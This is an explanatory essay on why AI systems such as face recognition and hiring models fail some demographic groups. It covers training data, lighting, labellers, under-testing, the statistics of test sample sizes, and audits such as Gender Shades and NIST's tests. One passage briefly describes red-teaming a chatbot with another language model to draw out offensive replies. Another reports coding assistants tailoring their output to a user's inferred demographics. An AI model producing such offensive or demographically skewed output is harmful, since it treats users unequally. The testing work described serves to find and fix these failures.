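A balanced collection is often smaller than an unbalanced one, because developers balance it by leaving photos out. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained the same network on the balanced collection that Neto and colleagues used and on a larger one. The larger collection has two million photos of 38,000 people, in roughly the ethnic proportions of the world's population. Because the collections differ in both size and balance, the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance, but it does resemble the choice that developers face.

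Linghu and colleagues used one threshold for everyone, as an international standard recommends and as a working system would. They object to the common practice of measuring each group's accuracy at its own best threshold, because this makes a system look fairer than it will be in use. They separated false matches, where the system takes two strangers for the same person, from false non-matches, where it fails to recognise someone. For each kind of error, they computed an inequality score, which is 0 if all groups have the same error rate and 1 if all the errors fall on one group.

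| Training set | Test set | Same-person pairs accepted | Inequality of false matches | Inequality of false non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Racial Faces in the Wild | 74.09% | 0.637 | 0.135 |
| Larger, unbalanced | Racial Faces in the Wild | 78.52% | 0.637 | 0.064 |
| Balanced | Balanced Faces in the Wild | 76.57% | 0.440 | 0.198 |
| Larger, unbalanced | Balanced Faces in the Wild | 74.93% | 0.820 | 0.135 |

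The larger collection seems at least as good in every respect on the first test set, but on the second it nearly doubled the inequality in false matches, the errors that matter most when police search for a suspect. A company that ran only the first test could sincerely report that balancing its photos was pointless.

The first test also measures false matches less precisely than its three decimal places suggest. Its scores move in steps of about 0.06 across all the methods Linghu and colleagues tried. This would happen if the comparison rested on about eleven false matches, because moving one pair of strangers from one group's count to another's could then change the score by a full step. The two identical scores of 0.637 are therefore weak evidence that balance had no effect.

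False matches are hard to correct because they come from the extreme end of the distribution of similarity scores. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve with the same spread in groups A and B, and the threshold is 3.7 standard deviations above group A's average. About 1 in 9,300 group A pairs will pass it. If group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher, about 1 in 3,000 group B pairs will pass, three times as many. Linghu and colleagues argue that balancing the training data can improve the averages without fixing this extreme end.

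They tried changing the training procedure instead, adding a penalty that pushes apart the different people within each group whom the network rates as most alike. On the second test set, with the balanced photos, a deeper network had an inequality score of 0.641 for false matches, compared with 0.440 for the smaller one. Adding the penalty to the deeper network lowered the score to 0.344 and slightly increased the number of same-person pairs it accepted. The photos were the same in all three cases, so design choices can widen or narrow a gap that people would tend to blame on the data.

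Developers who lack photos of a group can also try to generate them. Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness*, combined photos of 5,000 real people with images of 5,000 artificial ones, balancing both sets across four groups. In nearly all their tests of such combinations, fairness stayed the same or got worse, even compared with unbalanced real photos. The image generators probably explain part of this. A classifier labelled only 141 of the first 10,000 artificial people from one generator as African. The researchers generated more until the groups were equal in size, but a generator trained on few African faces may mostly produce variations on those few.

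### Lighting

Photos of different groups may also differ in quality. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) kept the same recognition model and changed which photos they compared. They used police mugshots of 2,798 white and 5,929 Black American women, and compared only photos of the same woman. The model gave the white women's pairs lower similarity scores on average, so it would fail to recognise white women more often. Comparisons between strangers usually favour white people. An article that reports "the racial gap" in face recognition without specifying the type of error may therefore get the direction wrong for one of them.

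The researchers measured the distance between the two groups' scores as

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu$ is a group's average score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. They then looked for pairs of photos with similar lighting. In one experiment, they matched each pair of photos of a white woman with a pair of a Black woman that had the same difference in brightness between its two photos. Among the 1,000 matches with the smallest differences, the distance between the groups fell by 46.8%. In another, they kept only pairs in which at least one photo had a varied mix of light and dark areas on the face, and the distance fell by 57.6%. Average scores rose for both groups, so in these selections neither group paid for the smaller gap.

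Overexposure seems to be part of the explanation. Many of the white women's photos had a single peak of brightness, often close to pure white. In 40% of those photos, roughly a quarter or more of the facial skin was too bright to show detail.

However, Pangelinan and colleagues selected from existing mugshots rather than varying the lighting themselves, so well-lit pairs may differ from the others in other ways. For example, police may have taken both photos in a pair with the same camera or only a few months apart. A stronger experiment would photograph the same people under several kinds of lighting. Even so, the gap changed greatly without any change to the model, which shows that blaming the training set on the basis of an error gap alone can be misleading.

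### Why balance helps in some tasks

Balancing the training data had a much clearer benefit in an early experiment on medical images. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal and colleagues trained networks to find diseases in chest X-rays, varying the share of women in the training set from none to all. The networks did worse on whichever sex had too few examples. Even when a quarter of the training images came from the minority sex, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with an even split.

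In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray Diagnosis?*, Weng and colleagues (2023) later varied the share of women again and found that imbalance was not the only cause of the gaps. Which sex did better differed strongly between two widely used X-ray collections, which suggests that anatomy alone was not the cause. They also cropped the breasts out of the images to test whether breast tissue caused the gaps by obscuring the lungs, but the gaps remained. They attributed the gaps to peculiarities of the collections.

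Much depends on how far a model can apply what it learns from one group to another. Suppose each example from group A is worth a fraction $t$ of an example from group B when the model learns about group B. The effective number of examples for group B is then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n_B + t\,n_A$$

Suppose error follows the learning curve from the earlier example, $2n^{-0.4}$ plus a floor of 2%, and the developers have a collection of 10,000 images. They can leave group B at 1,000 images or raise it to 5,000 by replacing 4,000 group A images with new group B images.

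| Value of $t$ | Error for B with 1,000 images | Error for B with 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing carries over) | 14.6% | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| 1 (everything carries over) | 7.0% | 7.0% |

Balancing the training data cuts group B's error by six points if nothing carries over, by less than one point if half does, and not at all if everything does. It doesn't change the error floor in any of these cases.

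Alloula and colleagues hypothesise that when developers adapt a model already trained on a large general dataset, balancing the new data across groups matters more if the model already represents those groups very differently. They studied this because earlier experiments had produced surprising results, including some in which leaving a group out of the training set entirely did not hurt the model's performance on that group. Balancing the data may therefore help one product and make no difference to another, and a company that wants to know has to train its model both ways and compare the results.

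### Four hundred engineers and one assignment

None of these experiments tested the people who build the models. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) studied about 400 engineers, most of them recruited from a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university. Nearly a third of the bootcamp participants had already worked as software engineers for a household-name company. Another 60 were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average.

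Every engineer got the same task, which was to write a program that predicts people's maths ability from the biographical details on a job application, then apply it to 20,000 people whose scores the engineer had not seen. This produced 8.2 million predictions. The true scores came from the OECD's international survey of adult skills, in which everyone had taken the same test. Most studies of hiring lack such complete data, because researchers know how well people do the job only if an employer hired them.

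The researchers assigned each engineer at random to one of four conditions:

- The control group received a skewed sample of the survey as training data.
- A second group received a representative sample.
- A third group received the skewed sample and a brief, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth group received the skewed sample, the reminder and a short paper in plain language about ways to correct for such a skew.

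In the experiment's public registration, *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Training Data?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) described the skewed sample, which was biased against women, as a "dataset of convenience" containing people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. As an illustration, suppose half of all men and half of all women score 300 and the rest score 220, so both sexes average 260. If the sample omits two thirds of the high-scoring women, the remaining women average 240. A program trained on this sample will learn that women score 20 points lower than men on average.

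Adding more women chosen in the same way would not help, because their average would still be 240. A sample with equal numbers of men and women could be just as misleading. An engineer who knew how the sample was chosen could count each high-scoring woman three times, which would bring the average back to 260. In practice, engineers rarely know exactly whom a dataset leaves out.

The researchers also varied the rewards. Students worked for a grade, and within each of the four groups the researchers randomly varied the accuracy needed to pass and the extra credit available. The freelancers were to compete for prizes and bonuses. In every case, the researchers measured accuracy on a representative set of people, so programmers whose programs underrated women lost marks or money.

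To check for discrimination directly, Cowgill and colleagues included candidates who were identical except for gender. This is a matched-pair test in which the outcome is one of thousands of possible scores instead of a yes or no. They also gave the engineers an implicit association test about gender and careers. People taking this kind of test sort words as fast as they can. Someone who is slower when "female" and "career" share a key than when "male" and "career" do supposedly associates careers with men, whether or not they would say so.

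### What the engineers' programs did

The skewed data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with the representative sample wrote less biased programs, but a third of the benefit came from their effort. They spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to the rewards. One plausible reason is that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data is good.

Female engineers, minority engineers and engineers with low scores for implicit bias did not write measurably fairer code than the others. VentureBeat misinterpreted the results and had to correct its headline and article, but the web address still contains the claim that white men are the worst at reducing AI bias. The corrected article says that individuals were more or less equally biased across race and gender. Klein (2020), in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, reported that both biased data and "biased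 programmers" had affected the outcome, but attributed this to the way data, effort and incentives reinforce one another, which is different from engineers writing their prejudices into the code.

The make-up of a team could still matter, for a statistical reason. The errors of two male engineers' programs were more likely to be correlated, meaning that the programs tended to go wrong on the same people and in the same direction. Suppose two programs have errors of the same typical size, $\sigma$, with an average of zero and a correlation of $\rho$. If a company averages their predictions, the mean squared error is

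$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Averaging the predictions of two equally accurate programs removes 20% of the squared error if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and half if their errors are uncorrelated. Cowgill and colleagues found that averaging a man's program with a woman's improved accuracy in this way, although neither was more accurate than the other alone. This gives some support to the complaint about Google's workforce after the Photos incident, even if the missing engineers would have been no less prejudiced than the ones Google had.

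The reminder about bias made programs more accurate, mainly by reducing variance, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given it did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. The researchers assigned the paper at random but could not control who understood it, so the engineers who did may have reduced bias because they were more capable, rather than because they read the paper.

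### Intent, data choice and the limits of the experiment

"Mostly caused by biased training data" describes the effect of the skew in this particular sample. The data would have explained less of the bias if the skew had been milder, and more if it had been more extreme. There is no fixed percentage of algorithmic bias that is due to data, just as the percentage of car crashes due to ice varies with road conditions.

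The engineers also worked with data they were given. In a company, somebody decides which photos to license, which records to use and when the collection is good enough. According to Metz, the people making those decisions at Clarifai were mostly white men who did not notice what was missing. In the experiment, any such oversight would have counted as a property of the data. The result is therefore better evidence of what engineers do after the data arrives than of whether people or data are to blame.

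The lack of a difference between groups of engineers is weaker evidence than a positive finding would have been. Only about 5% of the participants were Black or Latino, which is around 20 people across four conditions. Implicit association scores also vary considerably when the same person retakes the test, which tends to hide any link with behaviour. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest effect of the engineers' attitudes, though an effect large enough to rival that of the data is much harder to reconcile with the results.

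Above all, the experiment provides almost no evidence about deliberate discrimination. It tested whether engineers who were trying to be accurate let unconscious associations affect their programs. They had no reason to want women to score badly, and any who did would have lost marks for acting on it. A lender who wants to avoid a group of borrowers, by contrast, achieves that aim by giving them low scores. To study intent experimentally, researchers would have to instruct some engineers to disadvantage women without being caught, then see whether reviewers could identify their programs.

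Coding assistants have added a way for programmers' backgrounds to affect their programs that the experiment could not cover. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which AI systems generated 800 websites for two tasks, and the user's demographic traits significantly influenced the result. An assistant may now infer an engineer's background and adjust the design accordingly, even if the engineer asks for the same thing as everybody else. A comparison between groups of programmers would then partly measure a bias in the tool.

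### When a labeller's opinion becomes the data

People who label data influence a model more directly than programmers do, because the model learns to reproduce their labels. The best-known case is content moderation. To detect abusive posts, social media companies train models on examples that paid workers have marked as offensive or harmless.

Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that labellers in widely used datasets had marked posts in African American English as toxic more often than other posts. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label posts by African Americans as offensive. To look for a cause, the researchers then showed workers the same kind of posts with or without information about the dialect or the author's likely race. Workers who knew that a post was in African American English were significantly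 less likely to call it offensive.

This suggests that many of the original labels came from misreading. A phrase that is friendly between two speakers of a dialect can look like an insult to an outsider. If so, better instructions would prevent some of the harm, and the workers need not have been hostile. But the workers may also have changed their answers because they realized from the information that the study was about race and didn't want to look racist. The experiment shows that context changes the labels, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

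Hostility also seems to play a part. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues asked people to rate posts and answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. Researchers can't assign beliefs at random, so something else about these people could explain the difference. But a general tendency to find posts offensive can't explain it, because the difference runs in opposite directions for the two kinds of post.

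This doesn't contradict the engineering experiment, where attitudes made no detectable difference, because the two jobs are different.

The engineers were adjusting programs to match true test scores, so underrating women counted as an error. A labeller deciding whether a post is offensive usually can't be checked against a true answer, so the labeller's opinion becomes the standard.

Companies often have several people label each item and take the majority answer. Suppose a share $q$ of the workers always mark harmless posts in a dialect as toxic and the others never do. With three workers per post, the share of these posts that end up with a toxic label is

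$$3q^2 - 2q^3$$

If 20% of workers have the prejudice, the vote reduces the share of wrong labels to about 10%. If 60% have it, the vote raises the share to about 65%. Training can widen this difference. A model that can't tell these posts apart and gives them all the more common label would flag none of them in the first case and all of them in the second. A prejudice may therefore have no effect on the finished model unless most of the workers share it.

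Inconsistency in human decisions can help a model become less biased than the people it learns from. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* analyses models that learn from past hiring decisions. If a manager undervalues women but is erratic, he will sometimes hire women he would normally reject. The company then has records of how well they did, and a model that learns from those records may rate women more accurately than the manager did. A perfectly consistent manager would leave no such records. According to the analysis, such models are more likely to reduce the bias than to remove it completely, which would take extreme conditions.

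Those records must themselves be fair, but performance ratings may not be. *Decoding Gender Bias in Interviews* (Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre, 2025) studied 60,000 mock interviews on a platform for software engineers. Interviewers rated women's code 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for an objective measure of code quality. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that gap would put the average woman at about the 45th percentile of men. A company could easily train a model on ratings like these, although the interviewers were not labelling data for one.

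Giving the interviewers automated measures of performance did not reduce the gap. But when evaluators judged the code without a live conversation, there was no gender gap, whether or not they knew the candidate's gender. A company that had staff re-rate the code with the names removed would find the gap only if it compared the new ratings with those from the interviews. It would miss the gap if it tested only whether hiding the names changed how staff rated written code.

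## Test coverage and how failures go unnoticed before release

A model that fails one group badly can still pass well-run tests before release if those tests measure the wrong thing. The group may barely affect the average score. The test set may have too few photos of its members, or only easy ones. The scoring may also give an insulting error the same weight as any other.

### Averages that improve while one group does worse

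Companies often decide whether to release a new version by comparing its overall error rate with the old one's. Suppose group A makes up 95% of the photos in a test set and group B makes up 5%. An update lowers group A's error rate from 4% to 3% but raises group B's from 8% to 20%. The overall error rate falls from 4.2% to 3.85%, so the update passes. The company could find the problem by calculating each group's error rate from the same results, which takes almost no extra work if someone has recorded which group each photo shows.

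### How many photos a test needs

Separate results don't help much if the test set has only a few members of a group. Suppose an error strikes 1 in 2,000 photos of a group, and a team tests $n$ randomly chosen photos of its members. The chance that the team sees no error at all is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2000}\right)^n$$

With 500 photos, that chance is 78%. The team needs about 6,000 photos for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

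In practice the team doesn't know the error rate beforehand. It has a clean result and wants to know which rates that result rules out. If the true rate is $p$, a run of $n$ photos without a failure has probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, zero failures in $n$ tests shows only that the error rate is below about $3/n$.

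| Photos of the group | Chance of missing a 1-in-2,000 error | Highest plausible error rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 1 in 167 |
| 2,000 | 37% | 1 in 667 |
| 6,000 | 5% | 1 in 2,000 |

If users upload a million photos of the group on the first day, an error that affects 1 in 2,000 of them will occur about 500 times, so users are likely to find it first.

The arithmetic assumes that each photo is a separate trial. If an error depends on the person more than on the photo, 500 photos of 50 people are closer to 50 trials, and finding no errors rules out only error rates above 6%. If the group makes up 5% of a random sample, the team needs 120,000 photos to get 6,000 of that group, so collecting photos of the group directly takes much less work.

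Comparing two groups takes more data than people often expect. If the true error rates are 1% and 2%, a team with 500 photos of each group will see about 5 errors in one and 10 in the other. Two groups with the same error rate would differ by at least that much about one time in four. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the team needs about 2,300 photos of each group. NIST, the US government's standards institute, left some groups out of the results of an iris recognition test because it had too few samples of them, even though one analysis in the test used 311,452 searches. If an internal report listed "0 errors" for such a group, the system would seem to work well for that group.

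Large gaps are much easier to find. If a model is wrong for 35% of a group, as IBM's was for darker-skinned women in Buolamwini's test, the chance that it makes no errors on 20 photos of people in that group is about 1 in 5,500. A small test set can therefore explain why a company missed a rare failure, but not a common one.

### Test sets that share the training set's gaps

A large test set can miss failures if its photos differ from the ones users take. Suppose all of a company's photos of dark-skinned people come from a well-lit studio, where the model is wrong 3% of the time, but its users take phone photos at night, where it is wrong 15% of the time. If the developers hold back part of their collection for testing, they will measure an error rate of about 3% for dark-skinned people. Adding more studio photos would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal the 15% error rate.

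A random split can also put one photo from a concert in the training set and another in the test set. The developers then test the model on a face and a stage from its training data, so it scores higher than it would on a stranger.

Using someone else's test set doesn't help if it has the same skew. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two datasets that researchers used to test face analysis. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one, a US government benchmark, and 86% of the other. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of the government benchmark, so even a high error rate for them would have barely changed the overall score.

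### Conditions that cause failures only in combination

Zunger attributed the Google Photos error to one of many possible combinations of ordinary conditions. Six skin tones, five cameras, four kinds of lighting, three poses and three degrees of concealment make 1,080 combinations. To show an error rate below 1% in every combination, the team would need to test 300 photos of each without an error, or 324,000 in all.

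One way to reduce the work is combinatorial interaction testing. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025), a review of practitioners' blog posts, reports and technical articles, includes it among recommended practices. Testers make sure that every pair of settings occurs together at least once, rather than covering every full combination. In this example that takes at least 30 photos, since there are 30 pairings of skin tone and camera. Covering every set of three settings takes at least 120. Testing pairs can miss a failure that needs three conditions, and one photo per combination will reveal only failures that happen nearly every time.

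Sometimes the missing condition is outside the photo. Police and shops search a database of faces, and the more people it contains from a group, the more chances the program has to confuse a stranger from that group with one of them. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk about NIST's tests, approximates the false positive identification rate as

$$\text{FPIR} \approx N \times \text{FMR}$$

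where $N$ is the number of people in the database and FMR is the false match rate for a single pair of strangers. His example has 20,000 people from one group in the database and 80,000 from another, with false match rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. The program makes false matches only within a group. A thousand searches for strangers from each group then produce about 200 false alarms for the first group and 8 for the second.

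Suppose the vendor had tested the same program on a database with only 100 people from the first group. A thousand searches would have produced about one false alarm for that group and still 8 for the second group. Even though the test was run correctly, the vendor would have concluded that the second group was the one at risk.

Grother lists both low-resolution images and demographic effects as technical factors in false positives in real-time identification. NIST compares groups using high-quality search photos, so a good result in that test doesn't show how the program will perform on blurred faces from a ceiling camera.

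### Scores that count every error equally

Suppose the old version of a photo app makes 300 mistakes on a test set, all of them harmless, such as confusing dogs with horses. The new version makes 290 harmless mistakes and labels five people as animals, so it is rated better because it has only 295 mistakes in total. If the developers had counted each insulting label as 100 ordinary mistakes, the new version would have been rated worse, with a score of 790 against 300.

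The figure of 100 is a judgement, and another company might choose 20 or refuse to release after a single such error. Either way, someone has to decide before the test which errors count as serious. A rule of "no insulting labels" also requires a large enough sample, because a test on 500 photos would probably miss an error that occurs once in 2,000.

Testers can also measure something that has little to do with whether the product works. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that audits of hiring tools mostly check whether the tool selects protected groups at no less than 80% of the rate for others, and rarely mention whether it can identify good workers. A tool that picked applicants at random would usually pass the 80% check without being able to identify good workers.

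Even direct comparisons of error rates can disagree about which gap is larger. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in a million for one group and 1 in 10,000 for another, and the missed match rates are 1% and 2%. The gap in false matches is larger as a ratio (a factor of 100 versus 2), but the gap in missed matches is larger as a difference (1 percentage point versus about 0.01). *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that found no single fairness measure reliable for assessing demographic bias. A company that reports only one measure may have chosen it innocently, but a reader should want to see the underlying rates.

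### Generating tests automatically

Instead of collecting more examples, developers can have software write them. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, introduced a tool called Themis that automates the matched-pair test. For a lending program, it works as follows:

1. The tester lists the inputs the program accepts and the valid values of each, such as sex, income and postcode.
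2. Themis makes up an applicant by choosing a random value for every input.
3. It copies the applicant, changes only the characteristic under test, and runs the program on both versions.
4. If the decisions differ, it counts the applicant as a case of discrimination.
5. It repeats this until the estimated share of such cases is precise enough. About 385 applicants are enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

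Themis checks whether a program's answer changes when only a protected trait, such as race, changes. The test is easy to run because nobody has to know which applicants deserve a loan. Galhotra and colleagues ran it on 20 programs, 12 of them from earlier work on avoiding discrimination. Techniques meant to remove discrimination failed in many situations, and in the worst case a program discriminated in 98% of one class of inputs.

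The method can miss a program that discriminates through a proxy, because changing an applicant's sex leaves her postcode and job history as they were. The tool only checks whether the two answers match, and both may be wrong, so it can't measure a difference in error rates between groups. Random values also produce unrealistic applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of experience, and a failure on such an applicant may never harm anyone.

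Testing random applicants is also an inefficient way to find corner cases. Imagine a lender whose program takes two points off every woman's credit score and rejects anyone below 600. Changing the applicant's sex alters the decision only if the score is 600 or 601 before the deduction. If scores are spread evenly from 300 to 850, that is about 1 applicant in 275. Udeshi and colleagues (2018) built a tool, Aequitas, that starts with random applicants and, once it finds a failing pair, makes small changes to the other inputs to find more. It favours the kinds of changes that have revealed failures more often. Later tools use the model's internal calculations to choose changes that bring an applicant closer to the cut-off.

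A directed search can find thousands of applicants for whom this lender's program fails, but because the search targets failures, the count is a poor guide to how common they are among real customers. Developers need the search to discover possible failures and a representative sample to estimate their frequency.

Text needs different tools, such as LangTest, an open-source library mentioned in the practitioner documents that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed. It can rewrite test sentences, for instance by swapping names associated with different ethnic groups, and check whether a language model's answer changes. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions for another, a chatbot. They uncovered tens of thousands of offensive replies, and used the same approach to find groups of people whom the chatbot discussed in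 offensive ways. A model might write a prompt that a human tester would never have thought of, such as "I'm alone with an Algerian", though it would also miss some.

### Whether coverage measures predict failures

Programmers have long measured how thoroughly they test ordinary software by the share of its lines of code that run during the tests. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, because a single photo runs almost all of the code. The network's units, or neurons, respond more or less strongly depending on the photo. *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) therefore proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons that respond above a set level to at least one test input. A neuron that no test has activated might contribute to behaviour that nobody has seen.

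*DeepXplore* searched for inputs that both increased this coverage measure and made several models for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors, including steering mistakes by driving models. This doesn't show that coverage helped, because a search for disagreements would probably find errors without it.

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested neuron coverage more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated test sets with higher coverage and found that these detected fewer defects, contained inputs that were less natural and produced more lopsided predictions. Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2023) found that the diversity of a test set's inputs was a better guide than neuron coverage to how many faults the set would reveal.

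The sceptics have the stronger case, at least for discriminatory errors. A network recognises a face through combinations of neurons, and activating each neuron separately leaves almost all combinations untested. A test set of only white faces could plausibly reach high neuron coverage. Counting the people, lighting conditions and cameras in a test set is less sophisticated, but the counts refer directly to the groups and conditions in which users will encounter failures. Even a test set with good coverage by these counts may miss the combination that fails.

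### Gender Shades and the companies it named

Buolamwini's results for IBM came from *Gender Shades*, the best-known example of a cheap outside test. She and Gebru collected photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each person's skin tone. They then ran the photos through commercial sex-guessing programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

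Microsoft's program was wrong for 12.9% of darker-skinned people and 10.7% of women, but for 20.8% of darker-skinned women. It made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. A company that checked skin tone and sex separately would have found a problem but underestimated the error rate for darker-skinned women.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, about 15 months after the first measurements and six months after those were published. They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

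| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

Microsoft's mistakes on darker-skinned women fell from about 56 to about 4 in little more than a year, which suggests that the gap had been fixable all along and that no one had made fixing it a priority. Three companies made large improvements on the same photos, so poor photos or the difficulty of the task are unlikely to explain the earlier mistakes.

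It is less certain that naming the companies caused the improvement. Amazon and Kairos, the unnamed companies, had no earlier results for comparison, so they may also have improved from an even worse start. The named companies also knew which test they would face and could have tuned their programs to a similar one. Still, the gap between the named and unnamed companies is wide, and Amazon and Kairos could also have read the first study.

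Microsoft said in 2018 that it had expanded its training and test data and improved the classifier. This doesn't settle whether data or testing was to blame. If all three changes helped, the error may have come from the training data and gone unnoticed before release because of the old test set.

These results are now dated, and they concern guessing a person's sex, not recognising who the person is. According to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics*, NIST advised caution in drawing conclusions about face recognition from such studies.

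### Face recognition results in 2025 and 2026

NIST tests face recognition programs from developers around the world, free of charge, and publishes the results by group. In 2019, it found that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while missed-match rates often differed by a factor of less than three. In June 2026, Grother reported that false match rates still depended on demographic group for most of the programs submitted. Singal (2026) described the September results in similar terms in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

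The gap varies widely. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports a false positive identification rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. Elsewhere in the same results, the rates are at most three times those of East European women. In an example from Grother's talk, 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women produced a false match, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for East European men, though his slide gives the two rates different names.

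Part of the 200-fold difference comes from the database NIST searched, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If people are mostly confused with others from their own group, East Asian women had 3.4 times as many chances of a false match as East European women, so the difference per comparison is about 60-fold. West African women had fewer chances than East European women, so their 19-fold difference becomes about 50-fold. This puts East Asian and West African women much closer together than the published rates do. The correction is rough because some programs don't compare the photo with each face separately. NIST also warns that the rates don't carry over to other databases.

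NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that missed matches depend strongly on photo quality, including underexposure of dark skin, while false positives also occur with excellent photos and can result from under-representation in the training data. Grother notes that some Chinese programs have low false match rates on Chinese faces. Training data could explain this, but a Chinese developer probably also tests its program on Chinese faces and notices when it mistakes one for another. The low rates could therefore come from the training data, the testing, or both.

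If NIST has tested a program for free and published its results by group, the developer can't plausibly say that it had no way to discover the gap. A developer that saw the results and kept selling the program unchanged has moved from under-testing towards knowing tolerance. The shop or police force that bought the program may never have looked at the results. Grother advises operators to consider public results, collect their own data on false positives, find out who matches whom, and raise the threshold or choose another program if necessary.

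### What developers test and how they learn of failures

Interviews with developers suggest that many teams had no routine way of finding such gaps. The best-known study, by Holstein and colleagues (2019), used 35 interviews and a survey of 267 machine learning practitioners, as Nguyen and colleagues recount. Most interviewees said that their teams had no fairness measures to monitor. Teams often learned of serious problems from customers' complaints or bad press, and their own searches depended heavily on which problems team members could think of.

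Madaio and colleagues (2022) later spoke to 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies about planning disaggregated evaluations. The idea was familiar by then, but the practitioners struggled to choose performance measures, decide which groups to compare and find suitable data. Commercial pressure also led teams to put paying customers ahead of marginalised groups. Deciding not to test a group because the market is too small differs from never having thought of the test, because the team has made a choice, even if it has no idea what the test would have shown.

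Both studies used small samples of people willing to talk about fairness, and both predate the current generation of AI products. They are good evidence that such gaps in testing happened at large companies, but weak evidence of how often they happen today.

### Why practitioners blame data so much more than testing

Data seems to be the main cause of unfairness identified in the documents that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed. The researchers searched the web in July 2025, kept 65 documents and extracted 231 passages about the causes of unfairness. They classified 112 passages as attributing unfairness to data, 48 to model design, 28 to human judgement, and only 8 to gaps in evaluation and transparency.

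Counting documents instead of passages narrows the ratio from 14:1 to 6:1, with data coming up in 36 documents and evaluation gaps in 6. The categories also overlap. Nguyen and colleagues placed overemphasis on accuracy scores under model design, although a company that looks only at overall accuracy has an evaluation problem. They placed face collections containing mostly white people under data, but these may have been used for training, testing or both.

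The researchers also searched for causes, combining words such as "cause", "reason" and "factor" with words for violating a requirement. People who write about the cause of an error usually mean its origin. Practitioners evidently believe that better checks would help, since of 202 passages about managing fairness, 31 concerned monitoring and evaluation and another 9 concerned fairness testing, or about 20% together. But they seldom describe a lack of checks as a cause, and evaluation gaps made up about 3% of the passages on causes.

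Raji and colleagues similarly sorted 283 actual failures of AI products by what was wrong with the product itself, such as its design, implementation or missing safety features, and deliberately left out failures in the product's surroundings. A missing test is easy to overlook in such a scheme.

The count of 112 to 8 therefore mostly reflects what people look for. It can't be close to the true ratio, because every error that surprised its developers after release had an origin and also got past whatever checks they ran. This holds even if some of those checks were reasonable and missed the error by bad luck.

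### What would establish under-testing

An investigator should first ask for the test plan, dated before the release. It should list the groups, conditions and types of error that the team planned to check, and the results that would have stopped the launch. A plan that omits skin tone is strong evidence that nobody tested for it systematically. A missing plan is weaker evidence, since small teams often test without writing much down.

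The make-up of the test set shows whether the plan could have worked. An investigator needs the number of different people in each group, not just the number of photos, and the conditions in which someone photographed them. With an estimate of the error rate, $p$, the chance that the test would have revealed the failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the program fails on 5% of a group's photos, 60 suitable photos would have given a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A company that used none, or that used 60 but did not separate the results by group, under-tested. If the error rate was 1 in 2,000 and the company tested 6,000 suitable photos without seeing a failure, the company was unlucky.

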